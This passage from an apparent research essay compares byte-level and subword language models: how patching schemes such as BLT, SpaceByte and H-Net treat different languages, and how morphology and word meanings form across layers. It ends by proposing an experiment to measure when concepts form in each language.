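| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
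|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | **4.1** | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | | | | |
| दिल | 0.3 | 0.5 | **4.2** | 0.9 | 0.5 | **2.6** | 0.9 | 0.4 | **2.3** |

The English word starts one patch and stays whole. In the Hindi word, the first two bytes of each character are easy to predict because nearly all Hindi characters begin the same way. The third byte distinguishes the characters, so each patch starts there, in the middle of a character. One patch contains the last byte of द and the first two bytes of the vowel sign after it. The large transformer would again receive fragments, although no tokenizer had split the word.

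H-Net learns where to place the boundaries between chunks of bytes. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), an encoder processes the bytes, and a routing module then predicts the probability of a boundary at each position. H-Net combines the bytes between boundaries into chunks, runs its main network on the chunks and converts the results back into bytes. The original routing module bases its prediction on the cosine similarity between vectors (*Scratchpad Patching*, 2026).

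The one-stage H-Net in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) has a 24-layer main network, with four layers before it and four after. Its target is an average of six bytes per chunk. A two-stage version groups about three bytes at a time, then combines about three of those groups into a chunk of roughly nine bytes. If each chunk were a whole word, all 24 main layers would be free for processing beyond word assembly, but the main network would still have to assemble any word split into several chunks.

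### How patches can favour some languages

Patches can bring back the differences between languages that bytes were supposed to remove, because the number and quality of patches depend on the language. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) lists the patching rules that different models use, each of which favours some languages in its own way.

| Model | Where a new patch starts | How languages can differ |
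|---|---|---|
| MEGABYTE | After a fixed number of bytes | Languages that need more bytes get more patches |
| SpaceByte | At word boundaries marked by spaces | Languages without spaces get shorter patches |
| BLT | At bytes that are hard to predict | Languages that the small model predicts badly get more patches |
| H-Net | Where the routing module predicts a boundary | The length target is an average, so individual languages can be far from it |

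In Ziegler and colleagues' count, the Hindi sentences need 2.59 times as many bytes as the English ones, so they would also need about 2.59 times as many fixed-size patches.

Using spaces to group bytes creates a different imbalance. *SpaceByte* (2024) explains that its rule groups the three bytes of each Chinese character into one patch but doesn't group characters into words. Ziegler and colleagues report an average of 120 bytes for a Chinese sentence and 129 for an English one. At three bytes per Chinese patch and about six per English patch, the Chinese sentence would need about 40 patches and the English one about 20, even though the Chinese sentence has fewer bytes. In preliminary experiments, SpaceByte did worse than subword transformers on Chinese.

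BLT also seems to divide text in some languages into more patches than in others, according to a 2026 study cited in *The Right Byte First* (2026). We would expect this if the small model knows some languages better than others, but the counts alone don't show whether the cause is familiarity, UTF-8 or the languages themselves.

Where patch boundaries fall can matter as much as how many there are. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* tested a BLT model on worked arithmetic solutions. After "16 − 3 − 4 =", the model can easily predict that a digit comes next, so the entropy is often too low to start a new patch, even though choosing the right digit requires computation. Forcing a new patch after every equals sign, while keeping the total number of patches the same, raised the share of correct results by 19 to 33 percentage points. Two languages split into the same number of patches could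 therefore still get different results if the boundaries fell in more useful places in one of them.

Another difficulty is that many patching rules have to place a boundary without access to the text that follows. *Bolmo* (2025) points out that subword tokenizers can look ahead. Given "Hello Wor!", a tokenizer can make "Wor" a token because it is followed by "!" and not "ld". Bolmo restores this ability when the model reads a prompt. Looking ahead may help most in languages such as Thai, which don't put spaces between words, but this would need testing.

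Learned boundaries can follow the structure of words quite well. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, trained a modified H-Net on Persian and compared its chunk boundaries with those between meaningful parts of words. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary boundaries, was 73.8 percent. The model also predicted text better than a Persian GPT-2 with a BPE tokenizer. The study covers only Persian, so it doesn't show whether one model could find equally good boundaries in several languages.

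### MYTE's byte codes

Researchers can also change the bytes themselves. MYTE, which Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces many of UTF-8's character codes with codes for morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. The number of morphemes varies less between languages than the number of characters, so MYTE can make the same content more similar in length across languages. It shortens text most in languages that UTF-8 represents with many bytes.

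This reduces the inequality in byte counts, but it also means that a model reading MYTE has to recognise a code for a whole morpheme instead of building the morpheme from letters. If such a model formed Hindi concepts earlier than a UTF-8 model, the cause could be the shorter text, the more meaningful units, or both. MYTE also needs a list of morphemes for each language, so the quality of that list could become a new source of inequality.

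### Morphology in mT5 and ByT5

*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) comes closest to testing delay. It compares grammatical information in the Base versions of mT5 and ByT5, using small classifiers trained on each model's vectors at every layer. In 43 tests across 17 languages, the classifiers had to identify a word's number, case, gender or tense from the vector at its last token or byte.

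The classifiers predicted morphological features more accurately from mT5's embeddings than from ByT5's. Accuracy for ByT5 rose sharply after the embedding layer, and by the last layer the two models were almost equal, averaging 82.6 percent for mT5 and 82.9 percent for ByT5. Dang and colleagues conclude that ByT5 learns morphology later and needs more layers to reach the same level.

The difference at the embeddings was almost inevitable. In mT5, the last token of "walked" may be the whole word or the ending "ed", either of which reveals the tense. In ByT5, the last byte is only "d", which doesn't reveal the tense because words like "bread" also end in it. No layer has yet combined that byte with the others, so the early gap comes from the input rather than from how fast the model works.

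How quickly ByT5 closes the gap with mT5 matters more for the layer-budget argument. The researchers emphasise ByT5's large improvement from the embedding layer to the first layer and write that it captures morphology in its early layers "on par with mT5", which suggests a short delay. However, they compare curves from single runs and don't calculate how many more layers ByT5 needs to reach a given accuracy.

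The models also differ in more than their tokens. ByT5-Base has six more encoder layers than mT5-Base, so Layer 6 is a third of the way through its encoder and halfway through mT5's. ByT5's vectors are twice as wide, which could help a classifier, and it was trained on about a quarter as much text. ByT5 catches up, which shows that a deep enough encoder can make up for tiny pieces in this task, but a byte-level model with mT5's 12 encoder layers might not catch up.

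The averages don't show how much the results differed between languages. The classifiers did much better with mT5 in Turkish (94.8 versus 83.7 percent) but with ByT5 in Hindi (87.5 versus 67.8 percent). The Hindi result is surprising if words with more bytes are harder for a model to assemble. However, mT5's Hindi average includes an exceptionally low gender score of under 25 percent, so that one test may explain much of the gap.

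Morphology is also separate from meaning, since a suffix can show that a word is plural even if the model hasn't worked out what the word refers to. A concept such as "flower" depends on the whole word, so it could form later than information about number or tense. The mT5 and ByT5 results therefore suggest that some of the information a model needs is delayed, but they don't measure a delay in concept features.

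### Word meanings in an English byte model

An older experiment tested word meaning directly, but only in English. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, trained a 40-layer transformer on bytes. They gave it single words, each followed by a space, and took the vector at the space because the model has read the whole word by then. They then compared the similarities between these vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are.

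On most of the seven word lists, the match with human ratings improved through Layer 10, then stayed level or fell slightly. If this improvement reflects assembly, then assembly took about a quarter of the model's depth. On two lists, one of rare words and one that tests strict similarity, the match instead worsened between Layers 4 and 6 and then improved through Layer 40. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model may store rare and common words at different depths.

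The evidence is weak because the best correlations were only 0.31 to 0.46. The study also didn't include a subword model of the same depth, so it can't show how many of the ten layers were due to the byte input. But the results for rare words raise the possibility that a word's familiarity affects how deep in the model its meaning appears, even when every word is read as bytes. In a multilingual model, a language with little training text could have many rare words.

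### Transfer measured in bytes

A byte-level model can learn from one language and apply some of what it has learned to another, although this doesn't necessarily involve shared concepts. de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, trained 10-layer models on about 6 billion bytes of English, Russian or Chinese, then fine-tuned them on as little as 6 million bytes of another language. They calculated how much text in the second language a new model would need to predict it equally well:

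data transfer = bytes a new model needs − bytes used for fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on 6 million bytes of Spanish, the English model predicted Spanish as well as a new model trained on about 127 million bytes of Spanish. The difference, about 121 million bytes, is the amount of transfer from English.

| First language | Transfer to Spanish | Transfer to Arabic | Transfer to Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
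| Portuguese | 164 MB | not tested | not tested |
| English | 121 MB | 101 MB | 103 MB |
| Russian | 68 MB | 99 MB | 51 MB |
| Chinese | 50 MB | 91 MB | 50 MB |

de Souza and colleagues emphasise that two first languages often give similar results, even when both are distant from the second language. They take this as evidence for knowledge that doesn't depend on any particular language. Portuguese helped Spanish more than three times as much as Chinese did, though, so similarity between languages clearly matters in that case.

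The calculation method may explain why some of the values are similar. The researchers tested new models on a few amounts of text and drew straight lines between the results. For Indonesian, the Chinese and Russian models' perplexities of 2.98 and 2.84 (lower is better) converted to 50 and 51 MB, while the English model's 2.61 converted to 103 MB. A small improvement in perplexity therefore adds about 1 MB in one part of the scale and over 50 MB in another. Twelve of the 27 main results lie between 47 and 52 MB, which could reflect this unevenness in the scale more than equal amounts of shared knowledge.

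The new models also begin with random weights, while the fine-tuned ones have already learned general skills, such as using earlier text to predict the next byte. Those skills can help in any language, even if the model doesn't connect the meanings of its words to those of words in another language. The experiment does show that a model can benefit from earlier training in another language without a shared subword vocabulary, but the model still uses the same 256 embeddings for both languages.

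### Matching translations from bytes or tokens

Reading bytes instead of tokens can make it much easier for models to match translations, but mostly when the languages share a script. Ziegler and colleagues trained small six-layer models that read tokens, bytes or images of text. For each group of five languages, they trained a new tokenizer on Bible translations, so the token models didn't depend on an English-centred vocabulary. The models then had to find each sentence's translation among 204 candidates. The table shows how often the first choice was correct. Chance is about 0.005.

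| | Tokens | Bytes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five languages in Latin script | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Five languages in Cyrillic script | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Five languages in five scripts | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The byte models' lead almost disappeared when each language had its own script. Ziegler and colleagues think the models use characters that languages share as anchors. Names and related words can have similar bytes even if a tokenizer splits them differently in each language. Russian and Ukrainian, which have very similar spellings, were the easiest Cyrillic-script pair for the byte model, at 0.56. English and Hindi have few such similarities, and using bytes for both didn't make their translations much easier to match.

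The training method limits what this result shows about ordinary language models. Ziegler and colleagues used contrastive training, which gives the model translated sentences and adjusts it so that the vectors of translations move together and those of other sentences move apart. A language model usually has to learn such correspondences from predicting text. The test also reduces each sentence to a single vector of at most 256 numbers, so it can't show at which layer a word's meaning formed.

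The small training set, with only 701 sentences per language, may also have favoured bytes. A token that never occurs in those sentences keeps an untrained embedding, while a model will see most of the bytes it needs many times. In the five Latin-script languages, however, tokens were better for identifying a sentence's topic, scoring 0.47 against 0.26 for bytes. A few familiar words can reveal a topic, and tokens provide those words more directly.

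### The experiment that would measure a delay

No published study appears to measure concept features layer by layer in a multilingual byte-level model. Harrasse and colleagues have already used cross-layer transcoders to trace such features in subword models, so the tools exist. A direct test would compare a subword model and a byte-level model that have the same number and width of layers and are trained on the same text, with equal content in each language. Both should predict the next token and use the same position encoding, because those choices can also affect how word representations form.

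Researchers would then examine both models after each word's last byte, find the word's concept features, and record the layer where each feature reaches half its maximum. They could compare English words that the subword tokenizer keeps whole with Hindi words that it splits. They could also add a character-level model to test whether the number of bytes per letter matters.

| Possible cause of an earlier start in English | Expected result |
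|---|---|
| Whole-word tokens | English features form later in the byte model, so the gap with Hindi shrinks |
| Fewer bytes per letter | A gap remains in the byte model but shrinks in the character model |
| More training text | The gap is small in every model, because each language has equal content |
| Script or language structure | A gap remains even in the character model |

Concepts might also form later in the byte model in both languages. Training the models at several depths would help distinguish a delay from a lasting weakness.

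*Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) proposes that researchers could change where a byte-level model places its patches while leaving its other abilities almost unchanged. Haltiuk hasn't yet tested this. If it works, researchers could give the same model good and bad patch boundaries in Hindi and compare its concept features, which would help isolate the effect of boundaries.

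Existing models would allow a smaller first test. *MonoByte* (2022) provides byte-level models that were each trained on one language, with text from the same domain, the same training setup and the same computing budget. These models can't show whether languages share features inside one model, but researchers could compare the layers at which word meanings become readable. They would have to choose the reading position carefully, because after the bytes of "car", the word could be complete or continue as "carpet". The meaning may therefore be harder to read from the vector at the final "r" than from the one at the following space. Thai has no space after most words, so reading English at the space and Thai at the last letter could create a difference in layers that comes only from the measurement.
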